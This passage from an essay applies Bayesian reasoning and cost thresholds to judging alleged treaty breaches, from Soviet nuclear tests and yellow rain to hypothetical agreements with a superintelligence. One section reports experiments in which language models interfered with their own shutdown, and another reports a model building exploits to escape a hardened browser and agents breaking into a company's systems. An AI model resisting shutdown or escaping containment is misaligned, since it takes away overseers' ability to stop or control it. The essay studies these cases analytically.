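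The formula also shows why adding evidence can mislead. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 18, would multiply to 324 and raise the probability from 1 per cent to about 77 per cent. But if both readings came from the same faulty meter, the second would add nothing, and the probability would still be 15 per cent. Most of the argument over Soviet nuclear tests was about this kind of shared error.

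### One explosion, two sizes

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limited underground tests of nuclear weapons to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither government ratified it for sixteen years, although both said they were observing it. Seismic stations around the world can easily detect an explosion that large, so nobody disputed that the tests had happened, only how large they were.

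Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how seismologists estimated an explosion's yield. The seismologists measured P waves, which are pressure waves that travel through the body of the Earth, at many stations and averaged the results into a magnitude. They then converted the magnitude into kilotons with a formula fitted to the available explosions of known yield, which were American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

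That would have been fine if the rock under Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out most of its tests, had been like the rock under Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, and transmits the energy well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked bigger at a distant station than an American one of the same yield.

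Published formulas show how much bigger. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, set two of them side by side, where *m* is the P-wave magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithms are to base 10:

Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.08, the Semipalatinsk formula gives log *Y* = (6.08 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.17, which is 149 kilotons and just under the legal limit of 150. The Nevada formula gives log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, which is 464 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The explosion and the seismograms are the same in both calculations.

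American scientists had an early warning in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for Longshot, an 80-kiloton device the United States exploded on an Alaskan island where the rock carries seismic waves well. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that studies inside the Defense Department had established the difference between regions by the early 1970s, but the government refused to accept them. When both sides began observing the treaty in 1976, the Air Force office that monitors foreign tests started reporting Soviet explosions well over the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow firmly rejected the charge.

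In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for the Soviet site, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data supported. Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2 of a magnitude unit, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. Van der Vink and Paine say the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

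The government kept its constants secret, so outsiders could not reproduce its estimates, but the published Nevada formula gives a good idea of what the smaller correction did. At the time, officials described their estimates as accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The table applies each correction to the same test of magnitude 6.08 and shows how often a lawful 150-kiloton test would give a reading at least as high as the resulting estimate if all the error were random.

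| Correction | Estimated yield | Chance of so high a reading from a lawful test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 kilotons | About 1 in 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 263 kilotons | About 1 in 18 |
| 0.4 | 149 kilotons | About 1 in 2 |

With the half-sized correction, an ordinary legal test looked like strong evidence of cheating. Repeating the measurement could not reveal the error, because the error raised the estimate for every Soviet test in the same way.

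The panel made this choice because missing a Soviet violation seemed worse than imagining one. That concern is understandable, but it has no effect on how large an explosion was. The panel should have given its best estimate of the yield and let the people who decided on accusations choose how much certainty to require. Instead, officials who read the estimates could not see that the panel had already skewed them, so any who were also cautious would have counted the same concern twice.

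### Checking the correction without the formula

To find an error that affects all the existing evidence, a judge needs other evidence that does not depend on the same assumption. Seismologists had several kinds, including Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and mostly avoid the hot rock deep below Nevada. Evernden and Marsh estimated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from surface waves, and again from P waves using the uncorrected Nevada formula. The P-wave estimates were three to four times higher, and agreed with the surface-wave estimates only after a correction of about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic test site.

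Earthquake records provided another check, because P waves travel more slowly and lose more energy in hot rock. Their arrival times at stations across two continents therefore show how much weakening to expect. This method also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. A third method, which compared the shape of the waves' frequency spectrum near the source and far away, gave about 0.35. The three methods make different assumptions, but all gave values above the official 0.2.

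Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields averaging about 175 kilotons for the five largest recent tests at Semipalatinsk, still above the limit. They thought the tests might really have been somewhat over the limit, the correction might have been too small, or the local rock might have affected the readings. The Office of Technology Assessment published a different calculation by the Columbia seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, which used a correction of 0.35 and put the six largest tests at an average of about 150 kilotons. The evidence against a pattern of tests at two or three times the limit was therefore much stronger than the evidence against a few tests at 170 kilotons. The treaty's drafters had expected small overshoots, since nobody can predict a yield exactly, and had allowed for one or two unintended ones a year.

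The office also considered what the method would find when applied to a party that was presumably complying, and any judge of an ambiguous sign should do the same. Depending on the correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same method put roughly as many American tests above it. Nobody in Washington believed the United States was cheating, so the American results showed how often the method would wrongly indicate a violation.

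Some officials also argued that the Soviets had cheated because their largest tests in Kazakhstan grew noticeably about two years after the treaty took effect. If the early tests had been right at the limit, the later ones must have been above it, but nobody knew whether the early ones had been that large. The office noted that a similar increase had occurred before the treaty, and that the Soviet military might have moved its bigger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya. Either explanation would make the increase about as likely under compliance as under cheating, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1.

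### What uncertainty does and does not prove

American officials also misused the uncertainty in the measurements. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300, which suggested that Moscow could cheat by a wide margin without being noticed. Van der Vink and Paine replied that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or lower less than one time in 40, and that a cheater could not know in advance whether the error would make a test look smaller or larger.

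Repeated cheating would be harder to hide. With a factor-of-two error, a 200-kiloton test would appear legal about one time in five, but five such tests would all appear legal only about one time in 2,500. The second figure assumes that the errors are random from one test to the next. A cheat who knew of a permanent error in his favour could exploit it every time, which is another reason to look for shared errors before relying on averages. Combining different kinds of seismic wave does not remove shared errors either. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, combining three independent methods, each with a factor-of-two error, would reduce the error factor to 1.5, but any mistake about the geology would remain.

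In June 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the evidence of a "likely violation" had grown stronger. Asked for his reasoning, he said that the United States wanted to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so, and "that is why we say that it is likely" the Soviets were violating the treaty. But American monitors would have been just as unable to prove compliance if the Soviet Union had kept every term. Their inability to prove it therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it was not evidence of a violation. People are tempted to make the same mistake whenever an accused party cannot prove its innocence. It would be especially easy to make with a superintelligence, because humans could observe hardly anything that would prove it was complying.

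Officials disagreed about the charge well before the government dropped it. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls the argument from his time as the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. In 1987 the agencies split three to three on whether a violation was probable. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not think it was, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense did. Reagan sided with the accusers, and the official finding was a "likely" violation. Hafemeister says the whole dispute depended on the size of the correction. He also believes the process was political, because a charge of cheating relieved the pressure on Washington to join Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

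### The 1988 experiment

The obvious remedy was to explode a device of known yield at the Soviet site and record the explosion's seismic magnitude. The treaty's protocol had always provided for this by requiring each side to hand over data on two past tests for each geologically distinct area, but only once both had ratified. American senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, so the United States did not get the data that would have improved the measurements.

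Reagan preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. They estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 and presented it as more direct than seismology. But at around 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the explosion changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

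In 1988 the two governments tried the method at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured between 155 and 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. American officials announced that the test had complied with the treaty and that neither side had a problem with it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured the explosion at 140 kilotons, as planned. Both results were well within the claimed error of the American method. No American official proposed treating the high reading as a likely violation, although Washington had treated high readings of Soviet tests that way.

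The measurement at Semipalatinsk mattered more because an independent yield for even one explosion there let seismologists check their formula against Soviet rock, instead of inferring it from Nevada, and apply the result to every earlier Soviet test at the site. The Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out beforehand that a government with years of illegal tests to hide would be unlikely to invite this. The invitation was therefore itself evidence of compliance, but only to the extent that Moscow understood what calibration would reveal.

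Hafemeister says the United States dropped the charge in 1990, after the Semipalatinsk measurement and a proper allowance for the geology. Van der Vink and Paine describe only a partial retreat. The first Bush administration's report to Congress in February 1990 no longer called the violations "likely", but it said "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. It did not make clear whether the tests had been too large or the estimates had been wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making possible the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990.

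Later evidence has favoured the critics. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests. A station in Norway had recorded four of them, and although the distance made the signals weak, its measurements matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) re-analysed the old records and reported a remarkably good fit with yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. Both comparisons rely on figures from the accused government, but to falsify them it would have had to invent yields that agreed with instruments outside its control.

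Even so, the critics' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it appears. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study before he wrote his history of the dispute. Sykes sat on the study's advisory panel, and Evernden also contributed to it. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a test ban. Their case is convincing because several physical methods and the later Soviet figures all gave similar results.

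### Yellow spots on leaves

In the test-ban dispute, officials considered the right innocent explanation but gave it too little weight. When they made the "yellow rain" accusation, they had not considered the explanation that best fitted the physical evidence.

From the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft spraying a yellow substance over their villages, followed by bleeding, vomiting and deaths. Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan. On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence. A laboratory had found high levels of trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce, in a leaf and stem sample from Cambodia. Officials argued that the toxins did not occur naturally in the region in that combination and quantity. In terms of Bayes' rule, they were claiming that this evidence would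 be almost impossible if no one had used a weapon.

The yellow material was full of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, Thomas Seeley, an expert on honeybees, and their colleagues noticed that the grains were mostly hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them, and proposed that the spots were bee faeces. Wild Asian honeybees leave their nests in large swarms to defecate, and the droppings fall as a shower of yellow spots. In 1984 members of the group went to Thailand and were caught in such a shower. American officials had suggested that the enemy mixed pollen into the weapon to help the toxin reach the lungs. That was possible, but it assumed a deliberate reason for the presence of pollen, which bee droppings contain anyway.

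There was also reason to doubt the toxin findings. A US Army laboratory and British government scientists tested many more samples and could not confirm them, and trichothecene-producing moulds grow in South-East Asia. Investigators had relied heavily on a few positive results without first testing enough leaves, food and people from places where nobody had reported an attack. Those comparison samples would have provided a check on the toxin evidence, as the American tests did for the seismic method. The refugees interviewed also often knew beforehand which subject interested the interviewers.

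The bee explanation accounts for the spots much better than for the illnesses and deaths. Laotian and Vietnamese forces were attacking the Hmong, and many Hmong died while fleeing through the forest. Disease, hunger and conventional weapons could explain the deaths without a toxin, but nobody can now examine the bodies. The United States never formally withdrew its accusation. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified documents and the refugees' testimony in the journal *Politics and the Life Sciences* in 2007, and concluded that the evidence still favoured a chemical or toxin attack. Many Hmong survivors resent being told that they mistook bee droppings for a weapon.

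Most scientists who have examined the physical evidence accept the bee explanation. The spots should therefore count for almost nothing as evidence of an attack, since they would appear in those forests with or without a war. A chemical attack is still possible, but the case for one has to rest on the testimony and medical reports, which were never strong enough alone to support an accusation against a superpower. Roberts adds that some allies may have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

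### Bad meat in Sverdlovsk

Scepticism about an alleged breach can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax, and at least 64 died within about six weeks. The next year the United States asked Moscow whether the cause was a leak from a military biological laboratory in the city, which would have suggested a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

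The tainted meat explanation was reasonable, since anthrax was an old problem among livestock in the area and people can catch it from meat. New cases had also kept appearing for weeks. Many experts expected inhaled spores to kill within days, so the later cases seemed to fit a continuing supply of bad meat better than a single leak. Soviet doctors presented case histories to American colleagues during a visit in 1988, and many of the scientists who heard them found the account plausible. They included Meselson, who had discredited the yellow rain charge.

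Only the Soviet authorities could supply the medical evidence, and they had prepared the story it supported. Other evidence later discredited that story. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden their notes and tissue samples when the KGB removed the hospital records. The tissue showed damage to the lymph nodes in the chest, which is typical of inhaling spores rather than swallowing them. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said the military had caused the outbreak.

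Meselson then went to Sverdlovsk with a team that included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, who interviewed victims' families. They worked out where each victim had been during the day in early April. If meat had been the cause, the cases should have clustered in families and along meat sellers' routes. Instead, as the team reported in *Science* in 1994, most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died along the same line much further out. The strip ran in the direction the wind blew on 2 April 1979. Inhalation could also explain why cases had kept appearing for so long, because spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before they germinate.

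The map was decisive because it was very probable after a leak and extremely improbable after a sale of bad meat. The earlier evidence, a plausible cause and a polite delegation, would have been available either way, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. Judges can overrate such evidence as easily when it fits the innocent explanation as when it fits the guilty one. Looking for facts that would be hard to find if an explanation were false is a stronger test than checking that it fits the facts already known.

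### Models that kept working

Researchers have already had a small version of this argument over AI systems. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave language models simple tasks on a computer and then told them that the machine was going to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working, in some runs even when they were instructed to allow it. Press reports described this as self-preservation.

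Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought unclear instructions might explain the behavior. The models had a list of tasks to finish and a shutdown notice that would prevent them from finishing, and it was unclear which took priority. If the models were trying to survive, they should still resist when the instructions were clear, but if they were confused about priorities, they should stop. The researchers read the models' written reasoning, which was mostly about completing the tasks, and then rewrote the instructions so that the shutdown plainly took priority. In their tests, the interference disappeared.

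Palisade's researchers responded later that year with a larger study of more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. They varied the clarity of the instruction, where it appeared, and whether the prompt mentioned the model's survival. Clearer instructions greatly reduced interference for many models, which supports the DeepMind researchers' explanation. But some models interfered even when explicitly told not to, which ambiguity alone cannot easily explain. Some were also more likely to interfere when the prompt suggested they would never run again. That result does not establish a wish to survive, because a model trained on human stories might imitate a character who resists being switched off. A strong habit of finishing tasks would also explain much of the interference.

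The exchange was useful because each side named a result that would count against its explanation and then changed one condition at a time. Yellow rain investigators rarely managed that. The AI researchers could also rerun the same event thousands of times, while a judge who suspects a breach in the real world sees it only once. Investigators could try to reproduce the incident with a copy of the same system, but the copy might behave better if it recognised the reconstruction.

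*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with human wishes, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Enthusiastic researchers reported conversations with their animals, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, frame by frame, he found that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in work on AI: reliance on striking anecdotes, too few comparison conditions, vague theories, and words such as "wants" and "schemes" that presuppose the conclusion.

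The critics were right about the comparison conditions. If a model "resists" in 30 per cent of runs, the number means little until someone has tried the same test with a harmless interruption in place of the shutdown. But the criticism applies only partly to a broken agreement, because a breach depends on what the system did, not why. If a term forbids a system to interfere with its own shutdown, a system that interferes merely to finish its arithmetic has still broken the term, just as the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal even if its builders only wanted to save money. Motive does affect how serious the breach is, what the system is likely to do next and whether clearer wording would be enough to prevent another.

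A judge should state the probability that the conduct occurred separately from the probability of each explanation for it. In the shutdown tests, the conduct is close to certain because the logs record the interference. The possible explanations are confused instructions, an overlearned habit of finishing tasks, imitation, and something like a wish to continue, and their probabilities would vary by model. If the judge reported only the probability of the conduct, most listeners would supply a motive themselves, and the press coverage in 2025 suggests they would choose the wish to continue.

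## Deciding how sure to be

After the electricity reading, the judge in the data-centre example thought it about 15 per cent likely that a hidden copy was running. Whether 15 per cent is enough to act on depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. The threshold probability is the probability of breach above which responding is better than not responding. It may be 4 per cent with one set of harms and 90 per cent with another. It can exceed 100 per cent, in which case no amount of evidence would justify the response.

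### Deriving the threshold

Let *R* be the cost of responding, which the injured party pays whether or not there was a breach. Let *F* be the extra cost if the accusation turns out to be false, such as damage to the agreement. Let *L* be the loss from a breach that nobody answers, and *e* the share of that loss that a response would prevent, from 0 to 1. *R*, *F* and *L* must be in the same unit, which could be money, lives or an arbitrary scale. There are four possible outcomes:

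| | Breach | No breach |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | *R* + (1 − *e*)*L* | *R* + *F* |
| Do not respond | *L* | 0 |

If *p* is the probability of a breach, not responding has an expected cost of *pL*. Responding has an expected cost of *R* + (1 − *p*)*F* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Responding is therefore better when:

*pL* > *R* + (1 − *p*)*F* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves *peL* > *R* + *F* − *pF*. Adding *pF* to both sides and dividing by *eL* + *F* gives the threshold:

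*p* > (*R* + *F*) / (*eL* + *F*)

The same rule is easier to interpret as odds. The judge should respond when the odds of a breach, *p* / (1 − *p*), exceed (*R* + *F*) / (*eL* − *R*). The numerator is the loss from responding if the accused is innocent, and the denominator is the net gain from responding if the accused is guilty. Doctors use the same reasoning when they decide whether to start treatment before a test has confirmed the diagnosis.

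### Three cases

In each case below, responding costs 10 and a false accusation adds 20.

Suppose first that an unanswered breach would do 100 units of harm and a response would prevent 80 per cent of it. Responding to a real breach gains 70 units and responding to an imaginary one loses 30, so the threshold for responding is 30 / (70 + 30), or 30 per cent. The 15 per cent at the data centre is too low to justify a response, and so is the 23 per cent that the judge would reach after finding the cooling plant in working order. Sending an engineer to look at the plant could still be worthwhile, because an inspection costs little and involves no accusation, so its threshold is much lower.

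If the loss from an unanswered breach rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the threshold for responding falls to 30 / 820, or about 4 per cent. One correct response now gains 790, enough to offset 26 mistaken ones. A judge who thinks a breach is 15 per cent likely should therefore respond, although the accusation would probably be false.

In the last case the loss is 100 again, but a response would prevent only 5 per cent of it. The formula gives 30 / 25, or 120 per cent. Even if the judge were certain of the breach, he would lose 10 by responding and prevent a loss of only 5. Responding can only make sense when *eL* is greater than *R*. Otherwise, the injured party needs a better response rather than better evidence. Reagan's advisers were close to this position in July 1988. The budget director's unanswered question, whether a declaration would bring the radar down, was about *e*.

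The last case leaves out deterrence. A response that comes too late to undo this breach may still discourage the next one, as Iklé hoped. If that deterrence is worth 30, adding it to the denominator lowers the threshold from 120 per cent to 30 / 55, or about 55 per cent. Anyone who says that a response is pointless because the damage is done assumes that there will be no later breaches to deter.

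### What courts and inspectors require

Institutions that judge breaches seldom put numbers on these costs, but the formula helps explain the levels of proof they require.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, uses the most demanding standard. In the case that Bosnia brought against Serbia over genocide in the 1990s, Bosnia argued that it had only to show that its account was more probable than not, because the case concerned a broken treaty rather than a crime. Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. In its judgment, ICJ (2007), the Court required evidence that was "fully conclusive" for charges of such gravity, and applied the same standard to whether Serbia was responsible for the acts. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".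 The Court did not give a percentage for either standard.

In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but it did not find that Serbia had committed genocide. The two charges had different legal elements, so the standard of proof alone does not explain the different results.

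A court in this position has good reason to set a high threshold. It ruled more than eleven years after the Srebrenica killings, so its judgment could prevent little of the harm, and wrongly declaring a state guilty of genocide would have done lasting damage. Suppose that such a mistake would do as much harm as the breach, with *F* and *L* both at 100, and that a judgment could undo a fifth of the loss. With *R* still at 10, the threshold is 110 / 120, or about 92 per cent.

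A party has since met the Court's standard. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. According to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the judges kept the "fully conclusive" requirement and the rule that they can infer an intent to destroy a group from a pattern of conduct only if that is the only reasonable inference. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that they decided neither counterinsurgency nor a plan to drive the Rohingya out could reasonably explain the conduct. All fifteen judges had the same evidence and the same standard, but Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* reports that the six dissenters questioned whether the evidence of intent was strong enough.

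The Court had acted long before it was sure. The Gambia filed the case in November 2019, and according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the judges ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence ten weeks later. Such orders require a plausible claim and an urgent risk, but they don't find anyone guilty. *R* and *F* are therefore small, and a much lower level of proof is enough.

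Investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who identify the users of such weapons in Syria, work to a lower standard. In their fifth report, OPCW (2026), they concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. They define this standard as a sufficient and reliable body of information. To meet it, they reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and used the chemistry to test whether somebody could have staged the scene.

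The team can work to a lower standard because it has no authority to make a final finding that a state has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. It establishes facts and passes them to the organisation's member states, which decide on non-compliance and its consequences, and to bodies that prepare criminal cases. Its mistakes can still do harm, but other people have a chance to catch them.

The ICJ had already explained in 2007 why such a conclusion would not satisfy it. Bosnia had relied on early rulings by the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, including arrest warrants that judges issued on "reasonable grounds". The ICJ gave those rulings no weight. It pointed to the trial of Momčilo Krajišnik, a Bosnian Serb politician. In 2005 the judges refused to dismiss the genocide charge against him midway through, because the evidence could have supported a conviction. After hearing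 the whole case, they acquitted him of genocide because the prosecution had not proved intent. A human–AI agreement should therefore state which standard each step requires, so that neither side treats a ruling that there is a case to answer as a verdict.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) states its standards as numbers. Its inspectors check that governments are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. They compare the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount they measure. Every measurement has some error, so they have to decide how large a gap counts as an alarm. The agency's safeguards glossary says the acceptable chance of a false alarm should be very small, such as 1 per cent. The inspectors choose this figure before running the test, to limit the number of false alarms they have to investigate. If they ran 100 independent tests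 on honest operators at a 1 per cent rate, they would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. At 5 per cent, they would be almost certain to have one.

The agency tolerates far more missed diversions. It commonly sets its checks to detect a diversion 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, which leaves an 80, 50 or 10 per cent chance of missing it. It accepts these risks mostly because of the cost of checking. The agency calculates how many items to inspect as *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up, where *N* is the number of items, β the accepted chance of a miss, and *D* the number of items a thief would have to take. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 1.6 kilograms of plutonium in each. A thief would need five of them to reach 8 kilograms, the amount the agency treats as possibly enough for a bomb. Inspectors would have to check 5 containers for a 20 per cent chance of detecting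 the theft, 13 for 50 per cent and 37 for 90 per cent.

An 80 per cent chance of missing a shortage on one visit matters less if the inspectors come back. Ten independent visits, each with a 20 per cent chance of detection, would find a lasting shortage about 89 per cent of the time. They would give much less protection against a breach that does its damage before the second visit.

These percentages are error rates, not probabilities of a breach. If the inspectors had put the chance of a diversion at 1 in 1,000 beforehand, an alarm from a test that detects 90 per cent of diversions and has a 1 per cent false alarm rate would raise it to only about 8 per cent. That justifies an investigation, and the agency's rules provide for one.

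### Acting when nobody can rule it out

AI developers sometimes act on much weaker evidence than any of these institutions would require for an accusation. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and had automatic monitors check the model's reasoning for signs of risky behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company would slow development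 until it had the right safeguards.

Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The suspicion about Astra proved correct. After more testing, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. For example, it had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The precaution had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and OpenAI warned that the extra safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but that followed a separate incident in which other agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

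OpenAI gave its judgment of what Astra could do, and did not accuse Astra of doing anything wrong. A locksmith's ability to open most of the front doors in his street doesn't show that he has broken into any of them.

The formula shows why a developer can tighten security on weaker evidence than a government needs to make an accusation. A developer that secures a model more tightly than necessary has accused nobody, so *F* is close to zero and the threshold becomes *R* / *eL*. With the figures from the first case, the threshold is 12.5 per cent instead of 30, and with a loss of 1,000 it is 1.25 per cent. The developer can also drop the precaution quietly if later tests are reassuring, whereas a government that withdraws an accusation has already damaged the agreement.

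The IAEA makes the same distinction. When planning standard inspections, it assumes it cannot rule out a state's ability to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else it knows about that state. This assumption determines how often inspectors visit, but it does not count as evidence of diversion. When inspectors test for an actual diversion, they use a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent.

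"We cannot rule out a breach" would be a useless standard for an agreement with a superintelligence, because it would be true every day. American officials came close to using it over Soviet nuclear tests. Capability still matters, because a more capable system could do more damage, which raises *L*, and could perhaps defeat the response, which lowers *e*. If only a system able to break into hardened networks could have caused a sign, learning that the accused has that ability also makes the sign stronger evidence against it.

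### When the possible loss is enormous

The obvious objection to the formula is that humanity might lose everything if a superintelligence broke an agreement, and a large enough *L* makes any suspicion sufficient for an accusation. If *L* is 10,000 and the other figures stay as they were in the first case, the threshold is about 0.4 per cent. The judge in the data-centre example put the chance of a hidden copy at 1 per cent before he saw any electricity reading, so by the formula he should have made an accusation over every unlisted data centre without waiting for a sign. If *L* is a million, the threshold is about 1 in 27,000, and there is no point in weighing evidence.

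The arithmetic is correct, but the objection raises *L* by a factor of a hundred or more and leaves *F* at 20. People would make an agreement with a superintelligence because they expected to be in more danger without one. A false accusation that ends the agreement puts them back in that danger, and one that starts a conflict may cause the catastrophe they feared. *F* must therefore include some share of *L*. Similarly, *R* might be enormous if the response were to shut down data centres that hospitals and power grids depend on.

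The table starts from the first case and shows what happens to the threshold when these figures change.

| Assumption | *R* | *F* | *L* | *e* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.8 | 30% |
| Loss 100 times larger | 10 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| False accusation costs a tenth of that loss | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 11% |
| The same, but the response prevents little | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 51% |
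| False accusation costs as much as the breach | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Response costs half the loss | 5,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 63% |

When *L* and *F* are both very large, *R* hardly matters unless it is also huge. The threshold is then close to *k* / (*e* + *k*), where *k* is the ratio of *F* to *L*, however large the catastrophe is. Anyone who argues for acting on a faint suspicion because the stakes are existential therefore also has to show that a false accusation would be much less dangerous than the breach. That may be true if people can still switch the system off, but it is harder to believe if they can't.

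A low threshold does more harm when alarms repeat. In the earlier example, 585 of 10,000 data centres showed the suspicious reading and only 90 of them held a copy. At a threshold of 4 per cent, the judge would respond to all 585. If the costs just added up, this would be worthwhile, because responding would cost 15,750 and prevent losses of 72,000. But the judge would also have made 495 false accusations against the same AI system. An agreement with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each one would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving them all. A system that expects accusations whatever it does also has less reason to comply. The judge should therefore include in *F* the effect of each false accusation on the agreement's future. A 10 per cent chance of ending an agreement worth 500 adds 50 to *F* and raises the threshold in the second case from about 4 per cent to about 9 per cent.

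All these numbers are guesses. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would do after a false accusation. The formula is still useful if the judge works with ranges. Suppose he believes only that *k* lies between a tenth and one, and that a response would prevent 80 per cent of the loss. The threshold then lies between 11 and 56 per cent. He can respond if he thinks a breach is 70 per cent likely, and hold back if he thinks it is 5 per cent likely, without a more precise value for *k*.

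At 15 per cent he cannot avoid the question, but he can narrow it. He should respond only if he thinks *k* is below about 0.15. If a false accusation would do harm mainly by causing a conflict as bad as the breach itself, that means he must put the chance of conflict below about 1 in 7. His advisers can argue about that chance more productively than about the value of civilisation.

They should have that argument before there is an alarm. After an alarm, frightened people will tend to choose a large *L*, and people who have invested in the agreement will tend to choose a large *F*, so either group could find numbers to support what it already wanted to do. The IAEA's inspectors fix their false-alarm rate before they look at the measurements. The parties' judges could likewise write down their ranges for all four figures when the agreement starts and revise them on a fixed schedule. *L* would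 then already include the fear of missing a breach, so analysts would have no excuse for building that fear into their estimate of the evidence, as the Air Force's seismologists did.

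## Deciding how long to wait

The threshold formula compares responding now with never responding, but a judge who thinks a hidden copy is 15 per cent likely can also wait a week and look again. Waiting usually improves the evidence but weakens the response, and once the response window has closed, no finding can help.

### A budget of days

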